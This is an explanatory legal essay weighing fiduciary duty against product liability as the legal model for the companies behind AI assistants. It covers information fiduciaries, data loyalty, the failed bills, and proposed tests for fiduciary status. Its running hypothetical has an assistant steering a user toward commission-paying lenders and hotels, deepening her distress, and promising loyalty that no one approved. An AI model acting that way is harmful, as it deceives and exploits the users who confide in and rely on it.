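# Fiduciary duty or product liability as the legal model for AI assistants

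## What would each legal model require of an AI company?

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions, gives advice or keeps its user company. One that also takes actions, such as buying or booking, is usually called an AI agent. American lawyers and scholars have looked mainly to two bodies of law to work out what the company behind such a system owes its users. Fiduciary law requires people like trustees and lawyers to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. Judges developed both long before AI assistants existed, with land, money and machinery in mind.

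One evening, a user asks an assistant to help her get a loan. She is anxious about the debts she already has, so she talks to it for comfort until late, then has it book a hotel for a job interview. The company may be making money from each request without her knowing. A lender may pay it for referrals, long conversations may bring it revenue, and a hotel chain may pay it a commission. What does the company owe her if the loan turns out to be expensive, the conversation leaves her feeling worse, and the hotel costs more than a better one nearby?

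Under either model the duty would rest on a company, because software has no legal personality and owns nothing. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), argues that nobody could enforce a duty of loyalty against an AI agent, and that the agent would have no assets to pay a judgment. The brief places the duty on the developer, which trains the model, and on the deployer, which offers it to users. Often one company does both. Product liability leads to the same result more directly, since it applies only to those who sell or distribute a product. A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where a customer had booked a flight relying on a chatbot's false statement of the airline's policy, and it made the airline honour the statement. The law firm Torys explains in *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*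 that a chatbot is not a separate legal entity, so the company can be responsible for the chatbot's mistakes.

### Fiduciary duty

A fiduciary is a person or company with a legal obligation to act for the benefit of another, called the beneficiary, within the scope of their relationship. In *Pitts v. Rivas*, a 2025 Supreme Court of Texas case, Justice Rebeca Huddle lists trustees, guardians, executors, corporate directors, agents, business partners and lawyers as fiduciaries. The SEC (2019), the US securities regulator, has reaffirmed that investment advisers owe fiduciary duties under a 1940 federal statute. Some fiduciaries control another's property, but Laby points out in *Advisors as Fiduciaries* that others only advise. A doctor, for example, recommends a treatment and the patient decides. Advice alone does not make someone a fiduciary. Laby's counterexample is the car mechanic, who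 diagnoses the fault before repairing it but owes the customer no fiduciary duty.

"Agent" here has a legal meaning that long predates AI agents. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes summaries of American case law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees to have another, the agent, act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. "Principal" is agency law's word for the beneficiary.

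Loyalty distinguishes a fiduciary from an ordinary business partner, and American lawyers still take the standard from the New York Court of Appeals' *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928). In 1902 Walter Salmon leased the Hotel Bristol in Manhattan for twenty years. Morton Meinhard paid half the cost of converting and running the building in exchange for a share of the profits, and Salmon managed it. In January 1922, less than four months before the lease ended, the landowner offered Salmon a new lease covering the hotel and the lots around it. Salmon accepted through a company he controlled. Meinhard learned of the new lease in February, after it was signed.

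Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, described the conduct that courts demand of a fiduciary: "Not honesty alone, but the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". Salmon had fallen short by keeping the offer to himself, even though Cardozo accepted that he had very likely acted in good faith. The argument that Meinhard would probably have lost the bidding anyway did not excuse Salmon either, because he had denied Meinhard the chance to bid. The court imposed a constructive trust, meaning it treated Salmon as holding part of the new lease for Meinhard. Meinhard could claim half of the lease's value, less one share of the leasing company so that Salmon kept control.

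Even Cardozo limited the duty. The court assumed that if the owner had offered Salmon a building far away, Salmon could have kept the opportunity for himself. Judge Andrews, dissenting, would have reserved the strictest rule for trustees, executors and guardians, and required only fair dealing and honesty in looser relationships. The judges in this case, which is often quoted for its strictness, therefore disagreed about how much loyalty a relationship demands and over which matters.

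The Restatement breaks an agent's duty of loyalty into more specific prohibitions. An agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, or represent the other side in a deal with her. It may not compete with her while the relationship lasts, or use her confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. If the company were the user's agent when it booked the hotel, a secret commission from the chain would breach the rule on third-party benefits even if the room was excellent. Giving a lender what she had confided about her debts, for use in its marketing, would breach the rule on confidential information.

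She could consent to all of this, but her consent is valid only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every material fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect her judgment. Her consent must also concern a particular transaction, or a type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A blanket agreement letting the company earn any amount from anyone would probably not meet that last requirement.

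Fiduciaries also owe a duty of care, which requires them to act with reasonable competence and diligence. Many non-fiduciaries owe this duty too, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives the examples of employers towards their employees and businesses towards their customers. The law firm ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) uses examples to distinguish care from loyalty. A surgeon who makes a preventable error or a lawyer who misses a filing deadline may violate the duty of care. A doctor who accepts payments that bias his treatment or a lawyer who conceals a conflict of interest may violate the duty of loyalty. In the loan example, a recommendation based on a misread interest rate is a problem of care, while ranking lenders by what they pay the company is a problem of loyalty, even if every figure shown is correct. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Deciphering the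 SEC's Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers*, an investment adviser's obligation to act in the client's best interest covers both duties.

These duties exist only once the relationship is fiduciary. In *Fiduciary Principles in Fact-Based Fiduciary Relationships*, Kelly (2019) describes two ways a relationship can become fiduciary, status-based and fact-based. Most fiduciaries hold their position by status. A trustee, for example, is a fiduciary by virtue of being a trustee, so a court doesn't need to ask how much the beneficiary trusted them. In the remaining cases, a judge decides afterwards based on the facts of the relationship. Kelly's *Categorical Versus Ad Hoc Fiduciaries and the Domain of Fiduciary Duties* treats this distinction as an instance of the law's general choice between fixed rules and flexible standards.

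Judges have sometimes described the factual route broadly. In a passage quoted in LSU Law's *Fiduciary Duty*, an Illinois court in 1910 extended the principle to every case where one side places confidence in the other and the other gains "superiority and influence" as a result. The relationship could be "moral, social, domestic, or merely personal". On those words alone, a user who confides in an assistant every night might seem to qualify. New York courts use a narrower test, under which one party must have a duty to act for the other, or to advise for the other's benefit, on matters within the scope of the relationship. They applied it in litigation between the retailer eToys and its underwriter, Goldman Sachs, when considering whether the two had created a relationship of higher trust than their contract alone would produce.

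Plaintiffs who rely on trust alone often lose. In *Marmelstein v Kehillat New Hempstead* (New York, 2007), the plaintiff claimed that the defendant owed her a fiduciary duty because he had held himself out as a counsellor with expertise in women's issues. The court rejected the claim. In the Texas case, Rudolph Rivas argued that his accountants had become fiduciaries because they were also close friends whom he trusted, and he lost too. Huddle would abolish the factual route because, she argues, people should know before they act whether they carry so heavy a duty. She reports that the Texas court last found this kind of informal fiduciary duty in 1980. Scholars and legislators disagree about whether an AI company could qualify as a fiduciary by either route.

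### What a disloyal fiduciary must give up

A beneficiary who sues for damages has to prove a loss, as most plaintiffs do. She may also ask for disgorgement, which makes the fiduciary hand over its gain even if she lost nothing. Laycock, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars*, trace the rule to *Keech v. Sandford*, an English case of 1726. A landlord refused to renew a lease that a trustee held for a child, and granted it to the trustee personally. The court made the trustee give up his profits, even though the landlord would not have renewed the lease for the child in any event.

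Their closest example to the hotel booking is *Tarnowski v. Resop* (Minnesota Supreme Court, 1952). A buyer hired an agent to investigate and negotiate the purchase of a business, and the agent secretly collected a commission from the seller. The court ordered the agent to give up the commission, and held that he would have had to do so even if the buyer had profited from the purchase. In *Mosser v. Darrow* (1951), the US Supreme Court went further and held a trustee in a corporate reorganisation personally liable for profits made by key employees, whom he had allowed to trade for themselves in the securities of the company's subsidiaries. He was liable even though he made no money from the trades and argued that his own buying programme had benefited the trust.

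In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *Sripetch v. SEC* that disgorgement does not depend on financial loss. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch drew the rule from traditional principles of equity and from cases going back to the early 1900s. *Sripetch* concerned the SEC's powers against securities violations, so it supports the fiduciary rule only indirectly. Under *Sripetch*, the plaintiff must also still prove that the defendant gained by invading a legally protected interest.

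To calculate the gain, the beneficiary proves roughly what the fiduciary took in, and the fiduciary then has to prove any expenses the court should deduct, according to the law firm Severson's summary of a 2020 California decision about a conference organiser's secret profits. Suppose a hotel chain pays the AI company $20 for a user's booking, and the room was as good and as cheap as any she could have found. Her damages are zero, but in a claim for disgorgement the company would owe her $20, less the expenses it could prove. Over a million such bookings, the total would approach $20 million if the users could find a way to sue together.

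This is much of why plaintiffs want fiduciary status. A professional's client can often sue for malpractice without it, but Laby notes that a fiduciary claim covers a broader range of misconduct and makes damages easier to prove, and that a breach of fiduciary duty often carries more weight because people see it as more serious than negligence.

### Product liability

A product liability claim requires an injury but no prior relationship between the parties. In 1965 the American Law Institute endorsed section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts, which most states later adopted. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an online torts casebook, reproduces the text. Under section 402A, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user is liable for the resulting physical harm, even if it took all possible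 care and had no contract with the user. The Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, sorted defects into three categories, which most courts now use. These rules apply only to products, and whether software is a product is contested.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, typically in a single unit that was built incorrectly. A jury awarded Tiburicio Ledesma $215,380 after his Ford pickup, by his account, lurched and he lost control, hitting two parked cars. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial in 2007 because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. An AI company might release a corrupted copy of a model, but its users more often get exactly the system the company meant to give them, and any complaint then has to be about the design.

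Courts test for a *design defect* in two ways. Under the risk-utility test, which the third Restatement adopts, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The parties argue over how much the alternative would cost, how much less useful it would make the product, and how much injury it would prevent. Under the older consumer-expectations test, a design is defective when the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user, with the knowledge common in the community, would expect. Some courts accept either test. California's highest court had once refused to elaborate on what "defect" meant, as Green recounts in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, but in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* it let plaintiffs prove a defective design by either test.

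Suppose the user's late-night conversation deepened her despair and she then harmed herself. The risk-utility test would require her lawyers to describe a better assistant, perhaps one that ends the conversation and directs her to a crisis line, and to show that the company could reasonably have built it. Under the consumer-expectations test, they would argue that nobody who turns to an assistant for comfort expects it to make the danger worse. The choice of test can decide a case. According to CALI, the third Restatement has been controversial partly because it appears to require the plaintiff to produce the alternative design.

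*Failure to warn* covers a product that is dangerous because its instructions or warnings were inadequate, when reasonable ones would have reduced a foreseeable risk. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the third Restatement, later proposed treating this category more like design defects. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, their proposal would require the plaintiff to put forward a reasonable alternative warning.

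Product liability is only partly "strict", as lawyers often call it. A plaintiff claiming a manufacturing defect does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, as she would in an ordinary negligence case, so even a careful manufacturer is liable for a defective unit. Design and warning claims, however, depend on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, which are much the same factors that courts weigh in negligence cases. Torys notes that product liability in Canada is based on negligence throughout.

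Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, stresses that even under strict liability the plaintiff must prove a defect, causation and damage, and that people get hurt by products that work exactly as they should. When a driver named Thomas Jenner crashed into a bicycle shop, nothing suggested that his car had malfunctioned. In the Ledesma case, the central dispute was causation. Ledesma said that the rear axle assembly came apart and caused the crash, and Ford said that the crash tore it apart. The broken axle alone was not enough under Texas law, which required Ledesma to identify a specific defect and rule out other causes.

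The remaining limit matters a great deal for an assistant that gives financial advice. Section 402A covers "physical harm", and the third Restatement covers "harm to persons or property". This limit gives rise to the *economic loss rule*, under which product liability in tort generally does not compensate purely financial loss. It can compensate lost wages that follow from a bodily injury, and damage to property other than the product itself, but not a loan at a bad rate or an overpriced hotel room. The user in the example could therefore bring a product claim over the harm that followed the late-night conversation, but ordinarily not over the other two requests, however badly the company had designed the assistant. She might still sue for breach of contract, fraud or negligent misrepresentation, each of which has its own requirements.

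Her consent also has a different effect here. An adequate warning can defeat a failure-to-warn claim, and a court may reduce her damages if she knew of a danger and carelessly went ahead. But a warning generally does not excuse a company from adopting a safer design that was reasonably available.

| | Fiduciary duty | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A recognised fiduciary role, or facts that create one | Sale or distribution of a defective product by a business |
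| **Standard** | Loyalty, care and confidentiality within the scope of the relationship | No manufacturing defect, a reasonably safe design, adequate warnings |
| **Proof of harm** | Necessary for damages, unnecessary for disgorgement | Always necessary: injury to a person or to other property, caused by the defect |
| **Remedy** | Damages, disgorgement or a constructive trust | Damages for the injury and its consequences |
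| **Effect of consent** | Informed and specific consent permits a conflict of interest | A warning can answer a warning claim, but generally does not excuse an unsafe design |

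## Where did the idea of information fiduciaries come from, and why did it not become law?

Legal scholars were arguing that internet companies should owe fiduciary duties to their users long before today's AI assistants existed. Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online service providers and their users already had every element of a fiduciary relationship. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, argued in his 2004 book *The Digital Person* that companies should be fiduciaries of the people whose personal information they collect and use. Solove recounts this history on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, and says he didn't know of Kerr's article when he wrote the book. He drew instead on *Meinhard v Salmon*, the hotel-lease case, which he remembered from a law school class on corporations. He took from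 Cardozo's opinion the idea that the law can hold people to more than marketplace morals when one side of a relationship has far more power than the other.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional law professor at Yale, proposed the version that legislators eventually took up. He sketched it in a 2014 blog post and developed it in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes a definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that has taken on special duties about the information it obtains through its relationship with someone else.

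### From doctors to Facebook

Many fiduciaries, such as trustees, hold something valuable for another person. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), Balkin considers the case where the valuable thing is information about that person. Doctors, lawyers and accountants already have a duty to use a client's confidences for the client's benefit. A client can sue a lawyer who betrays her secrets, whereas a stranger who learned them would usually owe her no duty.

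According to the abstract of Balkin's 2016 article, the law treats professionals differently from strangers because clients depend on expertise they lack and cannot easily check what a professional does, yet professionals encourage clients to trust them. Balkin thinks many online companies are in much the same position. They keep their operations secret while inviting users to trust them, and users can't follow what happens to their data. *The First Amendment in the Second Gilded Age* (2018), a lecture he gave at the University at Buffalo, adds that what a company knows about its users makes them especially vulnerable to it. He regards these as the standard reasons for the law to recognise a fiduciary relationship.

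From this Balkin derives duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The company must keep data secure, and may share it only with partners who are equally trustworthy and accept the same duties, so that the obligations "run with the data". Under the duty of loyalty, the company may not use the data to benefit itself at its users' expense, and must work to avoid conflicts of interest. He adds these duties to those in the contract between company and user. If the company owed only what its privacy policy promised, it could remove its duties by rewriting the policy.

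In the lecture, Balkin applies the duties to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist, paid people a dollar to take a personality quiz. When they signed in with Facebook, he gained access to their data and their friends' data. About 300,000 people took part, which exposed the data of some 87 million. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting company. Facebook's policies at the time apparently allowed him to collect the friends' data, which shows why Balkin didn't want the duty to depend on a company's own terms. In his view, Facebook breached all three duties because it failed to vet or audit its partners, let third parties manipulate users to make more money for itself, and was slow to recover the data once it found out.

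These duties are still more limited than a doctor's. Balkin wrote in 2014 that the law need not treat Facebook or Google exactly like a paediatrician, and that their duties of candour and the limits on their self-dealing might differ. The test is the kind of trust a service invites and the dependence it creates, not the size of the company, and a search function alone doesn't make an application a fiduciary. In 2018 he said he would oppose a ban on targeted advertising, although he accepted that it regularly creates conflicts of interest. He would instead forbid companies to manipulate or harm users for profit.

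This duty would protect the information revealed by the user who wants a loan better than it would protect her from bad advice. A company that ranks lenders by the commission they pay, in the same order for everyone, can steer her towards a bad loan without using any of her personal data, so a duty built around data doesn't fit that case well.

Balkin also worked out a plan with Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School for getting the idea enacted. Zittrain had suggested that companies might volunteer to become information fiduciaries in return for government benefits such as tax incentives or legal immunities. In *The Atlantic* in 2016, the two proposed a "grand bargain" in which a federal statute, the Digital Millennium Privacy Act, would give companies that accepted the duties a safe harbour from state privacy regulation. Balkin also expected fiduciary status to help privacy rules survive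 free-speech challenges.

### Khan and Pozen's critique

By early 2019 the proposal had support from scholars, journalists and members of both parties in Congress, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had spoken encouragingly about it. David Pozen, a Columbia law professor, listed these supporters in a post on Balkin's own blog, Balkinization, then said that he and Lina Khan thought the proposal "likely beyond repair". Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) agreed with Balkin that the harms he described called for legal intervention, but they doubted that fiduciary law was the right kind.

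Their best-known objection concerns shareholders. Facebook was a Delaware corporation, and directors of Delaware corporations are expected to run them for their stockholders. Khan and Pozen argued that addictive use and inflammatory posts are generally good for Facebook's business, so putting users first would cost shareholders money. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), by the corporate law scholar Andrew Tuch, reviews the ways around this conflict that Khan and Pozen considered. They thought Delaware law would not let directors simply favour users. Directors might conclude that trustworthy behaviour pays in the long run, but Facebook had repeatedly declined to act on that theory. Legislators could rewrite corporate law, which Balkin and Zittrain had not asked for. The duty to users could also give way whenever it seriously threatened the company's value, but Khan and Pozen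 couldn't see what would then make it fiduciary.

Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that his model is "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders. But Khan and Pozen report conversations in which he seemed to accept that those duties would have to be cut back in important respects.

Tuch gives the fuller defence, pointing out that Delaware law places its duties on directors, while Balkin would place his on the corporation. Neither the directors nor the corporation would therefore owe two conflicting sets of fiduciary duties. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for clients while their directors serve shareholders. Courts also give directors wide latitude to decide what is good for shareholders. Outside corporate takeovers, a court is thought to have faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value only in *Dodge v. Ford Motor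 Co.* (Michigan, 1919), where Henry Ford had testified that his company existed to do as much good as possible and only "incidentally to make money".

Tuch's most important point is that directors must pursue profit within the law. A Delaware court has held that a director who causes the corporation to break the law is not acting loyally. If a statute required Facebook to serve its users in some respect, shareholders could not demand that the directors ignore it.

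This seems to answer the shareholder objection to a compulsory duty. The objection is stronger against the voluntary bargain of 2016, because directors would decide whether the company became a fiduciary and would presumably agree only if they thought it was good for shareholders. Pozen came close to this distinction in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, where he said that directors would keep putting shareholders' interests first unless a reform left them no legal choice. A compulsory duty with clear content would remove that choice.

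Even a compulsory duty would have to coexist with advertising. In their introduction to a *Symposium* on the critique, Khan and Pozen noted that advertisers were Facebook's only paying customers, and argued that it could hardly be loyal to users without dismantling its business of targeting ads by behaviour. Balkin had ruled out dismantling that business, yet his 2020 essay predicts that the fiduciary model will "transform existing business models". Balkin's two positions are compatible only if we can distinguish targeting an ad from manipulating the person who sees it. Tuch replies that a strong temptation to exploit customers is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty, as in asset management. But he concedes that a strict duty might force major changes on these companies and cut off some of their income, and that its defenders need to say how strict they want it to be. The business-model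 objection therefore shows that Balkin couldn't promise both real loyalty and little disruption, but not that a fiduciary duty is impossible.

Khan and Pozen also criticized the comparison with doctors. A doctor needs to know your symptoms to treat you, but Facebook could connect you with your friends without tracking you across the internet, and collects that data in exchange for the service. A patient also broadly understands and approves the terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests and traits.

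Balkin answers that the comparison is functional. His 2020 essay argues that users depend on these companies and are vulnerable to them because the companies use data to predict and control what people do. Solove complained on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen had taken the idea "far too literally", since he had wanted to borrow concepts from fiduciary law and adapt them to privacy. A legislature can borrow freely, but a judge applying existing law has to decide whether Facebook really resembles a recognised fiduciary, so the differences between them matter. Harold Feld, a telecommunications lawyer, conceded in *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, a contribution to the symposium, that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary. He thought Balkin's framework was valuable mainly as a model for statutes.

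A statute would still have to define disloyalty. James Grimmelmann, another contributor, agreed that platforms making recommendations should be loyal primarily to their users. But in *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, he worried that recommending things is so complex that courts and regulators would struggle to apply any definition of disloyalty. A rule against self-dealing is easy to give a trustee and barely interferes with managing a trust. A platform, however, has to put posts in some order, and almost any order will serve some of a user's interests at the expense of others. Balkin's 2018 lecture makes the content of loyalty depend on the nature of the business. His 2020 essay would let regulators inspect companies' algorithms, which might help them catch a company ranking posts against its users' interests, but they would still need to know what counts as disloyal. I think this objection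 did the most lasting damage.

Finally, Khan and Pozen feared that fiduciary duties would take the place of stronger reforms, such as breaking up dominant companies or banning certain ways of making money. Balkin replied that his model is no substitute for antitrust law, and that antitrust alone might leave threats to privacy in place or make them worse. He is surely right that a legislature could do both. Pozen agreed in theory but doubted that one would, because much of the proposal's appeal was that it required so little of the companies. Congress has enacted no information-fiduciary law, so his prediction has not been tested.

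The 2016 bargain, though, was designed to displace other regulation, since companies would have accepted the duties in exchange for relief from state privacy laws. Pozen called this a "raw deal for the public", citing California's privacy statute and the work of state attorneys general. By 2020, Balkin had changed his terms. He now wanted companies to accept fiduciary duties in return for their existing immunity from liability for what users post, and also to open their services to rival applications. The new terms answer much of the criticism, but it would have been considerably harder to persuade Facebook to accept them.

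### From fiduciaries to data loyalty

Neil Richards of Washington University in St. Louis and Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University tried to define loyalty more clearly. In a 2020 piece for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, they recall arguing in 2016 and 2017 that loyalty is the key to trust when people hand over personal information to get a service. Their main article, *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), proposes that legislators impose a duty of loyalty on companies entrusted with people's data and online experiences. The duty is meant to prevent self-dealing, so a company could not process data or design digital tools in a way that conflicts with the best interests of the people who trust it. It would have to act in their best interests only to the extent that they had exposed themselves to it.

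This duty covers design as well as data, so it deals better with the loan example. Ranking lenders by commission is a design choice that conflicts with the user's interests, even if the company used nothing she had told it. The duty is also less demanding than it sounds, because its scope is limited. A company that handles her search for a loan would not have to look after her health or her marriage. A legislature could adopt the rule without deciding whether Facebook is like a doctor, which avoids much of the argument over Balkin's analogy.

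Richards and Hartzog tried to make the duty more definite in a companion essay, *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022). They proposed that statutes combine a general duty with more specific ones for situations where self-dealing is most tempting. The specific duties cover what data a company collects, how it personalises its service, which outsiders it lets reach its users or their data, how it tries to persuade users, and how it arranges users' interactions with one another. A legislature could write a fairly concrete rule for each, such as a ban on timing offers to moments when a company's data suggests that a user is upset. The general duty would cover practices nobody had foreseen, but it would remain as open-ended as before.

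Critics kept calling data loyalty vague. In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* (Serwin, Richards and colleagues, 2026), Richards, Hartzog and two co-authors respond that courts have long applied loyalty rules to new circumstances, and that American companies can hardly call loyalty unworkable when their own directors are bound by it. This argument has some merit, but courts usually judge a director's loyalty by looking at particular transactions, and they have developed their standards over many decades of cases. A platform makes an enormous number of small decisions about what to show each user, and a comparable body of cases about those decisions would take years to develop.

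### The bills

Congress came closest to adopting the idea after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. When Mark Zuckerberg testified in April 2018, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, raised the idea with him. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said that perhaps the law should treat social media platforms as information fiduciaries.

In December 2018, Schatz and more than a dozen other Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have given online service providers duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. The duty of loyalty was narrow. It barred a provider from using identifying data to benefit itself to a user's detriment only if the use would also cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. Much ordinary nudging would have met neither condition. The bill lapsed a few weeks later,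 in early January 2019, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress.

The New York Privacy Act, introduced in 2019, went further. It would have required companies to act in consumers' best interests without regard to their own. It also stated that this duty would override any duty to shareholders, which addressed Khan and Pozen's main objection. The bill did not pass in that session either.

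By 2026 the prospects had hardly improved. Serwin and colleagues describe the United States as the only advanced economy without a comprehensive national data protection law, and think Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, given the federal push towards deregulation. More than a dozen states have passed their own general privacy laws. The national debate, however, has largely kept to the older approach of "notice and choice", in which a company discloses its practices in a privacy policy and anyone who objects can go elsewhere. That choice can be limited. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner said "Nobody's got to use the Internet" when he defended Congress's 2017 repeal of broadband privacy rules.

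Serwin and colleagues attribute part of the proposal's failure in the states to technology lobbyists, who told legislators that loyalty rules were radical and hostile to business. Scholars also weakened the proposal by arguing that it didn't go nearly far enough. Many accepted Khan and Pozen's critique, Tuch reports, and some privacy groups would support only legislation that dealt with it.

Serwin and colleagues also argue that a different kind of data loyalty already exists in Delaware, where directors must oversee the central risks to their company. When shareholders sued Marriott's directors over a data breach, the state's Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2021 because the board had tried to fix the problem. But the court called cybersecurity an increasingly central risk that deserves a board's attention. No court has yet expressly recognised a duty of data loyalty on this basis.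 Directors would owe such a duty to the company, so a hotel guest whose passport number had leaked could not enforce it.

### Why platforms were a poor fit

William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that the proposal "never took hold in law" because the relationship between digital platforms and their users lacked features that fiduciary law has always required. One is a defined purpose. A client hires a lawyer to win a case or draft a will, while people open Facebook for all sorts of reasons and often for none in particular. Another is meaningful delegation. Someone scrolling through a feed has not asked the company to handle her affairs or make a decision for her. Marks also thinks platform users lacked the right kind of vulnerability. A patient is vulnerable because she trusts her doctor's judgement, whereas a Facebook user is exposed mostly because the company has collected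 so much information about her, which could be true even if she distrusted it.

Marks's diagnosis explains the courts better than the legislatures. A judge asked to recognise a new fiduciary would look for features like these and might well not find them in a social network. Senators were free to impose the duty anyway, and the lobbying and the stalemate over federal privacy law seem enough to explain why they didn't. AI assistants differ from social networks on each point. Companies now routinely market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions. The woman in the loan example has a specific goal, asks the assistant to book a hotel on her behalf, and confides in it because she trusts it. Marks concludes that courts could recognise fiduciary duties in some of these relationships without new legislation, depending on the facts of each. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work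 For?*, likewise departs from Balkin by tracing the responsibility to human-like design rather than to the data a company holds.

Solove also returned to the idea in a 2026 post on TeachPrivacy, after OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced features that let their chatbots analyse a person's medical records. He agreed with the Duke law professor Nita Farahany, who had observed, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Solove wrote that it was long overdue for the law to regulate technology companies as information fiduciaries, above all when people use AI for healthcare or therapy. He would let both courts and legislatures develop the duty, and would extend it to third parties who induce a breach. He relies on *Hammonds v. Aetna*, a 1965 case in which a federal court in Ohio held an insurance company liable for persuading a doctor to betray a patient's confidences. On the same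 reasoning, a lender that paid an AI company for what a user had said about her debts might also be liable to her.

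## When would an AI company become its user's fiduciary?

An AI company holds none of the positions that automatically make someone a fiduciary, so a user who claims it owes them a duty of loyalty would usually have to rely on the facts of their relationship. Judges have little guidance on which facts should count when a company deals with someone through conversational software, and scholars have proposed several tests.

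### Which facts should count?

The simplest case is a company that was already a fiduciary before it used AI. Suppose an investment adviser replaces the staff who answer clients' questions with a chatbot. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that many legal rules depend on intent. Software has no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape those rules by automating. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of state of mind. A company could not lower its duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a person, so the adviser would owe its clients the same duties as before.

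Here the chatbot acts for the adviser, and the adviser answers to the client. This reasoning helps less with the company behind a general chatbot, because that company was never anyone's fiduciary. Ayres and Balkin would require the highest care whenever an AI agent "performs the functions of a fiduciary", but giving advice can't be enough to meet that test, since Laby's car mechanic gives advice without being a fiduciary. Marks criticises Ayres and Balkin for assuming an answer to the question of when fiduciary treatment begins. Ayres and Balkin also draw on product law as readily as on fiduciary law. They compare a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist, and would require its designers to test it, filter its output and warn users.

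Marks proposes looking at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. He places systems on a spectrum. At one end, companies deliberately market them for roles that fiduciaries traditionally fill. At the other, users attribute an authority to them that the systems never claimed. In those cases, a user's trust alone would presumably not make the company a fiduciary, just as Rudolph Rivas's trust in his accountants was not enough in Texas.

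His most original claim is that an AI system can create the duty on its own, through what it says and the trust it encourages, and that the deployer then bears it. Suppose the company advertises only a general assistant, but when the woman worried about her debts asks for a loan, the assistant replies that it is on her side and will find the best loan for her. No employee wrote or approved that reply, but on this view it could help make the company her fiduciary for the loan search. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* offers some support because the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said, although the chatbot's statements concerned the airline's policy, not its loyalty to the customer.

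The drawback is that a company could not easily predict its duties. Two users of the same assistant might receive different reassurances, so the company might owe loyalty to one and not the other, and discover this only in court. Justice Huddle's objection to informal fiduciary duties applies here too. But an AI company can do more than most defendants to avoid this, because it can test what its assistant tells people who ask for help with money, and train it not to make promises the company does not intend to keep.

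Marks would also limit a deployer's duties to what the system had in practice taken on, and the deployer would not become the user's doctor or lawyer. Users may reasonably expect less of a "doctor bot" than of a doctor, so the standard of care would depend on what the company built the system to do and what the system can actually do.

Erickson observes that companies build assistants to seem human and behave like advisers, which may lead users to believe that the assistant understands them, pays attention and knows its subject. He argues that creating this impression brings responsibilities. He offers this mainly as a principle for designers, and accepts that the law currently imposes no fiduciary duty on conversational AI. Human-likeness alone would be a poor legal test, because an agent with no personality that spends a user's money could harm her more than a talkative character in a game.

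The philosopher Benjamin Lange gives the most fully developed account in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), where he identifies three relevant features of extended use. The developer has discretion over things central to the user's welfare, including her mental health, decision-making capacity, time and attention. She is vulnerable to how the developer uses that discretion, because she cannot inspect the training or check whose interests it serves, and adjusting her settings won't protect her. She also comes to rely on the developer as she invests more in the assistant by sharing information, customising it and sometimes becoming emotionally attached to it.

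These features are not quite enough, since employers have similar discretion over their employees without being their fiduciaries. For Lange, the missing element is an undertaking, an express or implied commitment to act in another's interest, on which many theories base fiduciary status. In his view, a company commits itself to acting for the user by designing an assistant to express attentiveness, constancy and concern, even if its terms of service deny it. The undertaking is stronger when the company builds the assistant for support or sensitive advice, when the assistant invites the user to disclose a lot, and when the company expects her to keep returning.

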